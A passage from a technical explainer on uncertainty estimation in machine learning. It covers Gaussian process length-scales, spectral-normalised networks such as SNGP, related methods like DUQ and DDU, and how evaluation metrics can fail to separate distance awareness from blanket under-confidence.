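| 50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.22 |

Suppose familiar inputs usually lie about 0.5 from the nearest training point and novel ones about 3. With a length-scale of 1, the variance is 0.22 for familiar inputs and 1.00 for novel ones. With a length-scale of 0.1, the variance is about 1 and the mean returns to 0 for both, so the GP is uncertain almost everywhere, like model A, and would get nearly the highest possible entropy on novel inputs. With a length-scale of 100, the variance is below 0.001 for both, so the GP is confident almost everywhere.

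All three are distance aware, since their variance rises with distance from the training point. Apart from rounding errors, they rank inputs in the same order. Distance awareness does not guarantee that a GP's uncertainty is useful.

This has caused trouble in Bayesian optimisation, which uses a GP to search for the best settings of a process that is expensive to test. Researchers long believed that the method worked badly when there were many settings to tune. Hvarfner, Hellsten and Nardi (2024), in *Vanilla Bayesian Optimization Performs Great in High Dimensions*, traced much of the trouble to the length-scale. The expected distance between random points in a unit cube grows with the square root of the number of dimensions, so a length-scale that works for a few settings is far too short for many.

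In one dimension, the mean squared distance between two random points is 1/6, and a length-scale of 0.5 gives a kernel value of 0.72 at that distance. In 24 dimensions, the mean squared distance is 4 and the kernel value is 0.0003. Hvarfner and colleagues found that with this length-scale, even 5,000 evenly spread points in 24 dimensions were almost uncorrelated, so the GP returned to its prior mean and variance almost everywhere. Multiplying the length-scale by √24 brings the kernel value at the typical distance back to 0.72. When they scaled their length-scale prior this way, standard Bayesian optimisation beat specialised methods on many problems. *We Still Don't Understand High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization* (2025) treats this kind of scaling as necessary.

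Developers often choose the length-scale by maximising the likelihood of the training data. This can correct a bad starting value, but only if the likelihood changes enough near that value to guide the optimiser. If the length-scale starts much too short, the training points are almost uncorrelated, and making it slightly longer hardly changes the likelihood. *Standard Gaussian Process is All You Need for High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization* (2024) identifies this as the main reason for failures with the RBF kernel, and finds that the common starting value of 1 is unsuitable in high dimensions. The Matérn kernel, which falls more slowly at long distances, is less prone to this problem. Papenmeier, Poloczek and Nardi (2025), in *Understanding High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization*, also attribute failures to the starting values, and find that maximum likelihood is enough for state-of-the-art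 results once the optimiser avoids the problem.

### Kernels that do not depend on distance

A GP is distance aware only if its kernel makes it so. The linear kernel, k(x, x′) = x x′ for scalar inputs, describes straight lines through the origin. One noiseless observation at x = 1 fixes the slope of the line, so the variance is 0 at both x = 2 and x = 1,000,000. This certainty is correct if the function is a straight line through the origin, but otherwise the GP will make wrong predictions with the same certainty.

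Neural networks lead to a similar kernel. Under suitable assumptions about its random weights, a Bayesian network becomes a GP as its layers grow infinitely wide. For ReLU networks, the kernel depends on the lengths of the two inputs and the angle between them. If the network has no constant terms, two inputs on the same ray from the origin are perfectly correlated, so one noiseless observation removes all uncertainty along that ray. Hein and colleagues found that ordinary ReLU networks are overconfident along such rays.

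D'Angelo and Henning used this connection to test whether Bayesian networks detect novel inputs when the inference is exact. They compared several infinitely wide networks around two clusters of points, and with common architectures the uncertainty did not follow the distribution of the data. Finite networks behaved the same way, and *Are Bayesian neural networks intrinsically good at out-of-distribution detection?* (Henning, D'Angelo and Grewe, 2021) had reported the same pattern a few months earlier. Better approximations to Bayesian inference would therefore not solve the problem, which comes from the assumptions built into the network. Networks with cosine activations, by contrast, have a kernel similar to the RBF kernel.

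D'Angelo and Henning use a thought experiment to show why Bayesian inference alone does not guarantee uncertainty far from the training data. Suppose a model allows only two functions, which differ at every input. Once the training data rule out one of them, no uncertainty about the function remains, even far from the data.

They conclude that there is a trade-off, because assumptions that help a model generalise beyond its data also make it more certain there. For the function sin(x² + y²) from the previous section, a model that assumed the right repeating pattern should be confident in its predictions at many distant points, while an RBF kernel with a short length-scale would be uncertain at all of them.

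*Uncertainty Calibration in Bayesian Neural Networks via Distance-Aware Priors* (Detommaso, Gasparin and colleagues, 2022) makes the prior over a Bayesian network's weights wider for inputs farther from the nearest training example, with distance measured in the network's last hidden features. A single number, tuned after training, sets how quickly the prior widens. It acts much like a length-scale, since a poor value would again make the model too uncertain or too confident.

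### Cost and high-dimensional inputs

Even with a suitable kernel and length-scale, an exact GP is hard to use on large datasets. It requires inverting an N × N matrix, where N is the number of training examples, and the time this takes grows with the cube of N. Going from 1,000 training examples to the 50,000 in CIFAR-10 multiplies the time by 125,000. The matrix for CIFAR-10 would have 2.5 billion entries.

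GPs with standard kernels also tend to generalise poorly on high-dimensional inputs such as images. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the fact that the kernels cannot adapt to the structure of the data. With an RBF kernel on raw pixels, for example, a GP could be uncertain about a familiar digit shifted slightly to the left.

A neural network can learn features that ignore differences between a new input and the training data. Researchers have therefore applied an approximate Gaussian process to a network's features. This works only if the network does not map novel inputs to the same features as familiar ones, a problem called feature collapse.

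## How do spectral-normalised networks bring distance awareness to deep learning?

The best-known attempt to prevent feature collapse is SNGP (Spectral-normalized Neural Gaussian Process), which Liu and colleagues introduced in 2020 and developed further in 2022. It uses an approximate Gaussian process as the network's output layer and limits how much the hidden layers can distort distances.

### Feature collapse

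Suppose the inputs are points in a plane, with one class near (−1, 0) and the other near (1, 0). A network could classify every training point correctly with a single feature, the horizontal coordinate. But it would give (1, 0) and (1, 50) the same feature value, although (1, 50) is about 50 units from the data. A Gaussian process trained on this feature would have the same variance at both points. No other output layer could separate them, because the hidden layers have already discarded the vertical coordinate.

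Feature collapse is the mapping of distinct inputs to nearly the same internal representation. Liu and colleagues argue that ordinary training encourages it. Log loss keeps falling as the logits for the correct classes grow, so training stretches the features in the few directions that separate the classes. Differences in other directions become negligible by comparison, even if they would show that an input is novel.

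A network with a GP output is therefore distance aware only if two conditions hold. The output layer has to respond to distances between features, as a GP with an RBF kernel does. The hidden layers also have to preserve distances between inputs, at least roughly. Liu and colleagues write the requirement on the hidden layers as a bi-Lipschitz condition:

L₁ × d(x, x′) ≤ ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ L₂ × d(x, x′)

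Here h(x) is the network's representation of x, d is a distance between inputs, and L₁ and L₂ are positive constants. The lower bound rules out feature collapse. In the example above, (1, 0) and (1, 50) are 50 units apart but their features are 0 apart, so no positive L₁ satisfies the condition. The upper bound prevents a tiny change to the input, such as faint noise in an image, from moving the features far.

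For most tasks, a network cannot and should not preserve distances exactly. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 pixel values, and an image network reduces them to far fewer features, so it must discard some information. A useful network also has to ignore some differences, such as a small shift in a digit's position.

### Residual blocks

Many modern networks consist of residual blocks, which add a learned correction to their input instead of replacing it:

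output = x + g(x)

The input therefore has a direct route through the block. Suppose the corrections for any two inputs differ by at most α times the distance between the inputs. If two inputs are 1 unit apart, their corrections differ by at most α, so the outputs are between 1 − α and 1 + α apart. Each further block can multiply the distance by another factor in this range. A network with L − 1 blocks therefore satisfies the bi-Lipschitz condition with

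L₁ = (1 − α)^(L−1) and L₂ = (1 + α)^(L−1)

The table shows what this guarantees after 12 blocks for two inputs that start 1 unit apart.

| α | Smallest possible distance | Largest possible distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.28 | 3.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.0002 | 130 |
| 0.9 | 10⁻¹² | 2,200 |
| 1 | 0 | 4,096 |

When α is 0.1, the network keeps distances within a fairly narrow range. The theorem still holds when α is 0.9, but it then allows two inputs to end up a trillionth of a unit apart, which a GP could not distinguish from collapse. These are worst cases, and a trained network may preserve distances much better. Lowering α tightens the bounds but restricts what each block can learn, since at 0 each block could only shift all inputs by the same amount.

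### Spectral normalisation

SNGP limits α by limiting the spectral norm of each weight matrix inside the blocks. The spectral norm of a matrix is its largest singular value, which is the greatest factor by which it can stretch a vector. Common activation functions such as ReLU never increase distances, so if g consists of one weight matrix and such an activation function, α is at most the matrix's spectral norm.

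Computing the norm exactly at every training step would be slow, so SNGP estimates it by power iteration. The algorithm multiplies a vector by the matrix and then by the matrix's transpose, rescales the result to length 1, and repeats. Each round turns the vector further towards the direction the matrix stretches most. For a matrix that stretches one axis by 3 and leaves the other unchanged, a vector halfway between the axes gives an initial estimate of 2.24. One round raises it to 2.98, close to the true 3. Liu and colleagues found one round per training step sufficient.

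If the estimate λ exceeds a chosen bound c, the method multiplies the whole matrix by c/λ. Otherwise it leaves the matrix alone. With a bound of 0.95, the method would multiply the example matrix by 0.32, so the matrix would then stretch one axis by 0.95 and the other by 0.32.

### Did the experiments meet the theorem's condition?

The theorem requires α to be at most 1, and its lower bound is above zero only if α is below 1. In an appendix, Liu and colleagues report using an upper bound of 6 for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and 10 for a task with bacterial DNA. A bound of 6 does not rule out even complete collapse, because a block whose correction is g(x) = −x has an α of only 1 and turns every input into 0.

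They chose the larger bounds because tighter ones reduced the accuracy of convolutional networks. They advise searching for the smallest bound that keeps the original network's accuracy. They also suspect that the nominal bound differs from the real one, since the method controls the norm of a convolution imprecisely and other parts of the network rescale the layers. In 2020, they pointed out that α < 1 is sufficient but not necessary for preserving distances, and asked whether some other mechanism might be involved.

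On CLINC, a set of requests to a chatbot, Liu and colleagues used a bound of 0.95, but they applied it to only one dense layer near the end of BERT, a pretrained language network. They did not restrict the main layers because they thought pretraining had already taught BERT to preserve distances, and that more restrictions might do harm. The dense layer is not a residual block, so limiting its spectral norm limits how much it can stretch distances but not how much it can shrink them. The DNA network, as they describe it, had no residual blocks.

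The theorem therefore does not guarantee distance preservation in any of these experiments. Whether spectral normalisation helped is a question for the results.

### A Gaussian process as the output layer

SNGP avoids the cost of an exact GP with random Fourier features, which turn the GP into a linear model with a fixed number of weights. The output layer first computes

φ(x) = √(2σ²/D) × cos(W h(x) + b)

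Here D is the number of random features, usually 1,024, and σ² is the kernel's amplitude. The method draws the entries of W from a Gaussian distribution and those of b uniformly between 0 and 2π, and keeps both fixed during training. Each class has a vector of trainable weights β, and its logit is φ(x)ᵀβ.

The cosines work because the dot product of two inputs' random features, φ(x)ᵀφ(x′), approximates an RBF kernel. The product of two cosines is half the cosine of the difference between their angles plus half the cosine of the sum. Averaging over the random offsets b removes the cosine of the sum. Averaging over the random weights W turns the cosine of the difference into exp(−r²/2), where r is the distance between h(x) and h(x′). This is the RBF kernel with an amplitude and length-scale of 1.

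The average uses only 1,024 features, so it has some random error. For two distant points, the approximate kernel typically differs from 0 by about 0.03. On a one-dimensional regression problem, Liu and colleagues found that the approximation closely followed an exact GP apart from small ripples far from the data.

The length-scale matters less here than in an ordinary GP. Liu and colleagues set it to 2 throughout and found that performance was not very sensitive to it, probably because the network can adjust the scale of its features during training.

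### The precision matrix

Training fits the hidden layers and the output weights together, in the same way as in an ordinary network. To get a variance as well, SNGP uses the Laplace approximation, which treats the output weights as a Gaussian distribution centred on their trained values. For two classes, the inverse of its covariance matrix, called the precision matrix, is

Σ⁻¹ = I + Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) φᵢφᵢᵀ

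The sum runs over the training examples, pᵢ is the model's probability for example i, and I is the identity matrix. The precision starts out the same in every direction, and each training example adds precision in the direction of its own random features. The variance of the logit for a new input is φ(x)ᵀΣφ(x), so it is low if many training examples had similar random features and high if none did.

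Because of the factor pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), an example reduces the variance less when the model is confident about it. Suppose the amplitude is 1 and 100 training examples have identical features. If the model gives each a probability of 0.9, the variance at that point falls from 1 to 0.10. With a probability of 0.99, it falls only to 0.50. The variance of an exact GP for regression does not depend on its predictions in this way.

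With 1,024 random features, the precision matrix has about a million entries, however large the training set is. SNGP can compute it in one pass through the data at the end of training. When there are many classes, a separate matrix for each would take a lot of memory and computation, so Liu and colleagues used one matrix for all classes on CIFAR-100, CLINC and ImageNet.

### From variance to confidence

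To make a prediction, SNGP divides the logits by a number that grows with the variance, then applies the softmax function:

p(y | x) = softmax( logits / √(1 + (π/8) × variance) )

With two classes and a logit of 4, this gives:

| Variance | Divisor | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 0.86 |
| 100 | 6.3 | 0.65 |

When all classes share one variance, the divisor acts as a temperature that depends on the input. It doesn't change the predicted class, but it flattens the probabilities for inputs far from the training features and barely affects them for close ones.

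The same formula limited the confidence of Kristiadi and colleagues' Bayesian last layer, but that layer's logits kept growing with distance. SNGP's logits are bounded because cosines stay between −1 and 1. If the hidden layers preserve distance, the logits also shrink towards 0 far from the data, as they do in an exact GP. Liu and colleagues prove that the prediction then approaches the uniform distribution, which is the minimax solution for inputs outside the training domain. Their proof uses the exact RBF kernel, so with random features the prediction only comes close to uniform.

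SNGP needs only one pass through the network. In the 2020 experiments on CIFAR-10, it took 6.3 milliseconds per image, compared with 3.9 for a plain network and 38.1 for an ensemble of ten networks.

### The kernel amplitude and blanket under-confidence

The amplitude σ² scales the variance for all inputs, so it affects confidence much as a temperature does. If it is too large, it can make SNGP under-confident about everything. Suppose a familiar input and a novel input both have a logit of 4, with variances of 0.1 and 1 respectively. The table shows how their confidence changes if the amplitude multiplies both variances and the logits stay fixed.

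| Factor | Confidence on the familiar input | Confidence on the novel input |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.981 | 0.967 |
| 100 | 0.858 | 0.653 |
| 10,000 | 0.550 | 0.516 |

The familiar input has the higher confidence in every row. But with a factor of 10,000, a model that is right on 98 percent of familiar inputs has an average confidence of only 0.55 on them. A test based only on entropy for novel inputs would still rank this model above the other two.

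Liu and colleagues found that the amplitude had little effect on OOD detection, and suggest this is because multiplying all the variances by a constant does not change their order. But the order of inputs by confidence can change, because confidence also depends on the logit. If the familiar input had a logit of 3 instead of 4, its confidence would be lower than the novel input's when the variances are multiplied by 1 (0.950 against 0.967) but higher when they are multiplied by 100 (0.794 against 0.653).

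They set the amplitude by minimising log loss on a small held-out set of familiar data. This penalises a model that is under-confident on every input, and it needs no examples of novel inputs. They did not use the training data for this step because a large network fits it too closely. The values they chose ranged from 0.001 for the DNA task to 20 for CIFAR-10, so no single default would have worked.

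### Two ovals and two moons

With two-dimensional data, we can see directly where a model is uncertain. Liu and colleagues used two such datasets, one with two flat ovals that a straight line can separate and one with two interlocking crescents, or moons. Each class had 500 training points, and a separate cluster of novel points was left out of training. The researchers compared an exact GP with networks of 12 residual layers, all of which classified nearly every test point correctly.

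The exact GP was certain near the training points and uncertain elsewhere, including at the novel cluster. An ensemble of ten networks and Monte Carlo dropout were uncertain only near the decision boundary and confident about the novel cluster. The uncertainty of a network with a GP output but no spectral normalisation also largely followed the boundary. SNGP, which had both a GP output and spectral normalisation, produced uncertainty much like that of the exact GP.

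In the 2020 version, the main plots showed the variance of the logits for the GP methods, but a measure based on class probabilities for the ensemble and dropout. This favoured the GP methods. When Liu and colleagues plotted the probability-based measure for every method, the decision boundary had more influence on the GP methods too. The 2022 plots use one probability-based measure for all methods, and SNGP still resembles the exact GP. The plots also cover the familiar points, so readers could see if a method were under-confident everywhere.

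### Results on photographs

In the 2022 comparison that included IsoMax+, Liu and colleagues also tested SNGP and networks with only one of SNGP's two parts. The table shows the results for novel images of house numbers.

| | ECE, CIFAR-10 | AUROC, CIFAR-10 | ECE, CIFAR-100 | AUROC, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.028 | 0.946 | 0.107 | 0.799 |
| Spectral normalisation only | 0.027 | 0.945 | 0.111 | 0.798 |
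| GP output only | 0.017 | 0.964 | 0.034 | 0.835 |
| SNGP | 0.017 | 0.960 | 0.030 | 0.846 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.011 | 0.947 | 0.041 | 0.812 |

SNGP had nearly the same accuracy as the plain network on familiar photographs and was better calibrated, so its better detection of house numbers did not come from being under-confident on all inputs. The gains in detection were smaller when the novel images came from the other CIFAR dataset. AUROC rose from 0.893 to 0.902 for networks trained on CIFAR-10 and from 0.795 to 0.798 for those trained on CIFAR-100. The deep ensemble did better on both, with 0.914 and 0.814.

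Part of the gain in calibration may come from fitting the amplitude on held-out data. Liu and colleagues describe no similar tuning for the plain network, although a developer could fit its temperature in the same way. Mukhoti and colleagues compared the two networks using the same architecture and reported calibration after temperature scaling. On CIFAR-10, the plain network was better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.0085 compared with 0.018 for SNGP. On CIFAR-100, the two were close, at 0.046 for the plain network and 0.043 for SNGP.

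Their detection results were also less favourable to SNGP. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, SNGP's AUROC on house numbers was 0.940, against 0.944 for the plain network, but it did better on CIFAR-100 photographs (0.911 against 0.894). When the networks were trained on CIFAR-100 instead, SNGP did much better on house numbers (0.857 against 0.774).

Liu and colleagues tested whether SNGP works at a larger scale on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. SNGP classified 76.1 percent of the photographs correctly and the plain network 76.2 percent, but SNGP had a lower ECE (0.013 against 0.032). A deep ensemble had a higher ECE than SNGP (0.017), but it was more accurate and had a clearly lower log loss (0.857 against 0.93). The experiment shows that SNGP can be accurate and well calibrated at that scale, but it doesn't show whether SNGP recognises novel inputs, because Liu and colleagues reported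 no OOD detection results on ImageNet.

### Requests that a chatbot cannot handle

The CLINC dataset contains requests for 150 services that a chatbot offers, with 150 training sentences for each service. It also contains 1,500 out-of-scope requests, which fit none of the services. A useful chatbot has to recognise the out-of-scope requests and decline to act on them. Liu and colleagues trained BERT only on requests for the 150 services.

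| | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 96.5% | 0.024 | 0.897 |
| Spectral normalisation only | 95.4% | 0.037 | 0.922 |
| GP output only | 95.9% | 0.075 | 0.941 |
| SNGP | 96.6% | 0.014 | 0.969 |
| Deep ensemble | 97.5% | 0.013 | 0.964 |

SNGP detected out-of-scope requests slightly better than an ensemble of ten networks and took about a fifth of the computing time per sentence. The ECE here differs from the one on photographs because Liu and colleagues calculated it over familiar and out-of-scope requests together, presumably counting any answer to an out-of-scope request as wrong. A model can therefore lower it by being less confident on out-of-scope requests as well as better calibrated on familiar ones.

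### What does spectral normalisation add?

In the 2022 results, spectral normalisation made almost no difference on CIFAR-10. AUROC on house numbers was 0.964 with the GP output alone and 0.960 with spectral normalisation added, a difference within the variation between runs. The ECE was 0.017 either way. On CIFAR-100, SNGP did slightly better than the GP output alone. On ImageNet, spectral normalisation lowered the ECE from 0.017 to 0.013 in networks with a GP output, but raised it from 0.032 to 0.079 in networks without one.

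On CLINC, by contrast, adding spectral normalisation to the model with a GP output layer raised AUROC from 0.941 to 0.969 and cut ECE from 0.075 to 0.014. This is the paper's strongest evidence for spectral normalisation, but the theorem about residual blocks cannot explain the gain, because the bound was applied to a single dense layer that was not a residual block. The figures are also identical to those from 2020, so they appear to come from the original experiment.

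That matters because spectral normalisation also looked much more useful on photographs in 2020, but most of that advantage had disappeared by 2022. In the 2020 results, it lowered the ECE of the network with a GP output from 0.029 to 0.018 on CIFAR-10. For house numbers, it raised the area under the precision-recall curve, another measure of how well a score separates two groups, from 0.976 to 0.990. By 2022, Liu and colleagues had added the tunable amplitude and, for the CIFAR experiments, replaced a running estimate of the precision matrix with an exact sum. A better GP layer may have left less for spectral normalisation to correct. Nobody seems to have checked whether the gain on CLINC would shrink too.

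The scores are closer together on the DNA task. The networks learned to recognise 10 kinds of bacteria and then received sequences from 60 kinds discovered later. AUROC was 0.640 for the plain network, 0.658 with spectral normalisation, 0.654 with a GP output and 0.672 with both (SNGP). Each part helped, but even SNGP missed many of the unfamiliar bacteria.

Preserving more of the input does not automatically preserve the distances that reveal novelty. Liu and colleagues tried to detect novel inputs with the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input's features are from the nearest class average, relative to the spread of the training features. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and CIFAR-100 as the novel data, its AUROC was 0.891 for the plain network and 0.742 for SNGP. They suggest that networks with a GP output keep more information about an image's background, which obscures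 the differences that matter. Subtracting each input's distance to the average of the whole training set raised SNGP's AUROC to 0.899.

Data augmentation can teach a network more directly which differences matter. The developer trains it on altered copies of each image, such as rotated ones, that keep the original label, and the network learns to place the copies close together. With an augmentation method called AugMix, networks trained on CIFAR-10 distinguished its images from house numbers with an AUROC of 0.978 using the GP output alone and 0.976 using SNGP. Unlike spectral normalisation, augmentation requires someone to know which alterations leave the meaning unchanged, and this is easier to know for photographs than for DNA.

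### DUQ, DUE and DDU

DUQ (deterministic uncertainty quantification), which Joost van Amersfoort and colleagues proposed in 2020, gives each class a central point in feature space. Its uncertainty depends on the distance from an input's features to the nearest of these points, measured with an RBF kernel. To preserve distance, training penalises the network when small changes to the input have too large or too small an effect on the output. Liu and colleagues note that in a residual network this penalty can push what each block adds to its input towards 0, so that the block just copies its input. Mukhoti and colleagues could not get DUQ to converge on CIFAR-100. They also point out that DUQ's uncertainty does not distinguish ambiguous inputs from novel ones. A smudged digit whose features lie halfway between the central points for "1" and "7" is far from both, so it can get the same uncertainty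 as a picture of a shoe.

DUE (deterministic uncertainty estimation), from van Amersfoort and colleagues in 2021, keeps SNGP's spectral normalisation but approximates the GP with inducing points instead of random cosines. These are a small set of learned reference points in feature space that summarise the training data, and the quality of the approximation depends on where they lie. Like SNGP, DUE gets its uncertainty from the GP's predicted class probabilities. When Liu and colleagues tried this kind of GP on their one-dimensional regression problem, its average prediction did not return to 0 in the gap between two clusters of data, whereas an exact GP's did. They add that a more modern version might fix this.

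DDU (deep deterministic uncertainty), from Mukhoti and colleagues, trains a residual network with spectral normalisation and an ordinary softmax output instead of a GP. It then fits one Gaussian distribution per class to the features of the training data and measures how familiar a new input is by the density at its features. DDU flags the input as novel if the density is low, and otherwise uses the softmax entropy to judge whether it is ambiguous. For a network trained on digits, a smudged digit should have high density and high entropy, while a shoe should have low density whatever its entropy. Changing the softmax temperature does not affect the density, so under-confident probabilities do not make inputs look novel.

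With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and images of house numbers as the novel data, DDU had an AUROC of 0.979, compared with 0.940 for SNGP and 0.977 for an ensemble of five networks. Mukhoti and colleagues conclude that a specialised output layer is unnecessary if the features are good enough. Liu and colleagues considered methods like DUE and DDU too computationally demanding for tasks with as many classes as ImageNet, but Mukhoti and colleagues ran DDU on ImageNet. With a 50-layer residual network and ImageNet-O as the novel data, DDU's detection was better than chance but still weak, with an AUROC of 0.594 compared with 0.507 for softmax entropy.

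Spectral normalisation helped DDU more clearly than it helped SNGP on CIFAR-10, raising the density score's AUROC on house numbers from 0.961 to 0.979. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data, it made no difference on house numbers but raised the AUROC on TinyImageNet photographs from 0.781 to 0.831. These gains were for a residual network. In VGG-16, an older design without residual connections, spectral normalisation changed DDU's AUROC by less than 0.004 on all three novel datasets when the familiar data were CIFAR-10.

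## Which tests separate distance awareness from blanket under-confidence?

Most of the evidence for SNGP and DDU comes from accuracy and expected calibration error (ECE) on familiar data, and from AUROC for separating familiar from novel data. A model can do well on any one of these measures without being distance aware. A good way to judge a test is to find the least useful model that would still pass it.

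### Scores on familiar data

Model A, whose confidence is always 0.19, passes an accuracy test but fails on ECE, which is 0.76. By contrast, a model that gives each of the ten digits a probability of 0.1 has an ECE of 0 if the digits are equally common, because its accuracy is also 0.1.

*JUCAL* describes a trick that leaves a model's accuracy unchanged. For every input, the trick replaces the top probability with the model's overall accuracy and spreads the rest over the other classes. A digit classifier that is right 95 percent of the time would then have an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0, but its confidence would be 0.95 on every image, even a picture of a shoe.

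Log loss and the Brier score detect both model A and the uniform guesser because, as *Diagnostic Uncertainty Calibration* (2020) explains, they include calibration loss and the loss that remains after perfect calibration. The table splits the Brier score into these two parts, assuming that when a model is wrong, the correct digit is equally likely to be any of the other nine.

| | Calibration loss | Remaining loss | Brier score |
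|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform guesser | 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Model A | 0.64 | 0.10 | 0.74 |
| Model B | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

ECE concerns only the calibration loss, so the uniform guesser looks as good as model B. The Brier score includes both.

Even these scores barely penalise a constant confidence of 0.95. Model B also has a confidence of 0.95 on every familiar digit, so both models have a log loss of 0.31 there. Suppose half of the digits were so clear that the classifier always got them right, and it got 90 percent of the others right. A model with a confidence of 1 on the clear digits and 0.9 on the others would have a log loss of 0.27. No score on familiar digits can show how confident a model is on a novel input such as a shoe.

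### Scores for sets of predictions

Some methods output a set of probability distributions rather than one, and a larger set expresses more doubt. Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026), in *probly*, tested such methods on images that many people had labelled. They used the share of votes for each class as the true distribution and measured coverage, which is how often the predicted set contained that distribution. A set of all possible distributions always contains it, so blanket under-confidence scores well on this test, as it does on mean entropy for novel inputs. Hofman and colleagues therefore also measured set size, and found that methods with higher coverage produced larger sets.

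Manchingal, Mubashar and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Epistemic Predictions*, combine the two concerns in one score, where lower is better:

score = distance to the true label + λ × vagueness

The distance runs from the true label to the closest distribution in the set. For a single distribution, the vagueness is 0 and the score is the ordinary log loss. For the set of all distributions over ten classes, the distance is 0 and the vagueness is ln 10, or 2.303. If λ is 1, this set scores 2.303, the same as the uniform guesser and far worse than model B's 0.31. But if λ is 0.1, it scores 0.23, which is better than model B. Manchingal and colleagues let the user choose λ, so a user who sets it too low will prefer a model that outputs this set for every input.

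### Ranking novel inputs above familiar ones

AUROC brings in the novel inputs. It exposes a constant model, but not a network with flattened probabilities such as IsoMax+.

The choice of novel data also matters, so Hofman and colleagues report results separately for images close to ImageNet and images far from it. On the far images, a deep ensemble and several other methods clearly beat a plain network.

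The plain network was much more competitive at selective prediction, which uses only familiar data. In this test, a model rejects the inputs it is most uncertain about, and the score is its accuracy on the rest, averaged over all rejection rates. Most of that score comes from the model's overall accuracy. A model that is right 95 percent of the time and equally uncertain about everything rejects inputs at random, so it scores 0.95. If it were more uncertain about every wrong answer than about any right one, it would score 0.9987. A model with 97 percent accuracy and constant uncertainty would score 0.97, beating a 95 percent accurate model whose uncertainty identified errors only slightly better than chance.

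### How many times higher is the uncertainty?

Another common summary is the average uncertainty on novel inputs divided by the average on familiar ones. A model that is equally uncertain about every input has a ratio of 1. But a high ratio does not mean that the two groups are easy to separate. Toure and Stephens (2026) found this in *Not Just How Much, But Where*, using hospital records from the MIMIC-III database. They trained Bayesian networks to predict death in intensive care from 44 measurements, then used newborns as the novel patients. They compared softmax confidence with three measures of epistemic uncertainty: mutual information, the variance of the class probabilities summed over classes, and their own version of that sum, which gives more weight to variance in unlikely classes.

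| Uncertainty score | Ratio, novel to familiar | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Low softmax confidence | 1.24 | 0.688 |
| Mutual information | 1.61 | 0.802 |
| Summed variance | 1.71 | 0.778 |
| Weighted variance | 1.62 | 0.815 |

The summed variance had the highest ratio but the lowest AUROC of the three epistemic measures. Toure and Stephens explain that in both groups most variances were close to zero and a few were very large. The large values raise the average but do little to separate the groups. The same happened with a deep ensemble, where the summed variance had a ratio of 2.72, although the three AUROCs were almost equal (0.750 to 0.753).

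The ratio of mean uncertainties (novel to familiar) and the AUROC can diverge widely. In an extreme example, 100 familiar inputs all have an uncertainty of 1, while 99 novel inputs have 0.9 and one has 110.9. The ratio is 2, but the AUROC is 0.01. If all the novel inputs had an uncertainty of 1.01 instead, the ratio would be 1.01 and the AUROC would be 1.

The ratio can also increase when a classifier becomes overconfident. The two-class classifier with entropies of 0.090 on familiar inputs and 0.365 on novel ones has a ratio of about 4. Doubling its logits reduces the familiar entropy to 0.003 and the novel entropy to 0.090, which raises the ratio to about 30. The classifier still ranks the inputs exactly as before, but if its original probabilities were correct, it is now too confident.

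### Maps and steps away from the data

None of these measures involves distance. With two-dimensional data, researchers can see how a model's uncertainty changes with distance from the training data by plotting it across the plane, as Liu and colleagues did with the ovals and moons. The plot can reveal a region of false confidence even if no test input falls there.

The colour scale of an uncertainty map can hide under-confidence. When Ataei and colleagues compare their method with a Gaussian process (GP), they rescale each method's uncertainty to between 0 and 1, as *Is the Last Layer Sufficient for Uncertainty Quantification?* also does. After this rescaling, entropies from 0.688 to 0.692 span the same colours as entropies from 0.090 to 0.365, so a flattened network looks much like the original. A shared scale in the original units would show the difference.

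Simple datasets can also make ensembles look worse than they are. Mukhoti and colleagues point out that the two moons dataset is so easy to learn that an ensemble's members all generalise in the same way and rarely disagree. On photographs, their ensemble of five networks detected house numbers almost as well as DDU.

For images, researchers can move an input away from the data in steps. Hein and colleagues multiplied noise images by increasingly large factors. Mukhoti and colleagues used CIFAR-10-C, a set of CIFAR-10 photographs with noise, blur and other damage at increasing intensities, and plotted each method's AUROC at each intensity. DDU did better than SNGP and the plain network.

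The steps show whether a model responds to small changes as well as large ones, but the right response is not always clear. A slightly blurred photograph of a cat still shows a cat, so there is little reason for a model that classifies it correctly to be less certain. The direction of the steps also matters, because an ordinary network becomes less certain as inputs move towards a decision boundary, even if it would become more certain as they moved the other way.

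### Gaps between clusters

A gap between two clusters of training data is a harder test, because uncertainty has to rise as inputs move into the gap and fall as they leave it. But if the clusters belong to different classes, the decision boundary usually runs through the gap, so an ordinary classifier passes without being distance-aware.

Foong, Li and colleagues (2019), in *'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks*, avoided this problem by using regression, where the model predicts a number with error bars and there is no decision boundary. They trained small Bayesian networks on noisy points from two separate stretches of a sine wave. Mean-field variational inference, a popular approximation that treats every weight as independent of the others, gave error bars about as narrow in the gap as on the data. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slower and more accurate method, gave error bars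 that widened in the gap, which shows that the network could express the uncertainty but the mean-field approximation had lost it.

Foong and colleagues proved that this must happen in a simplified case. If a network has one layer of hidden units with fixed input weights, and its output weights are independent, the variance of its output is

Var[y(x)] = Σᵢ Var[wᵢ] φᵢ(x)² + Var[b]

Here φᵢ(x) is the output of hidden unit i, wᵢ is its output weight and b is a constant term. If the units are ReLUs, each φᵢ(x)² is convex, meaning it never bends downwards, and a sum of convex functions is also convex. Halfway between two points, a convex function cannot exceed the average of its values at those points. If the variance is 0.01 at both clusters, it is therefore at most 0.01 in the middle of the gap.

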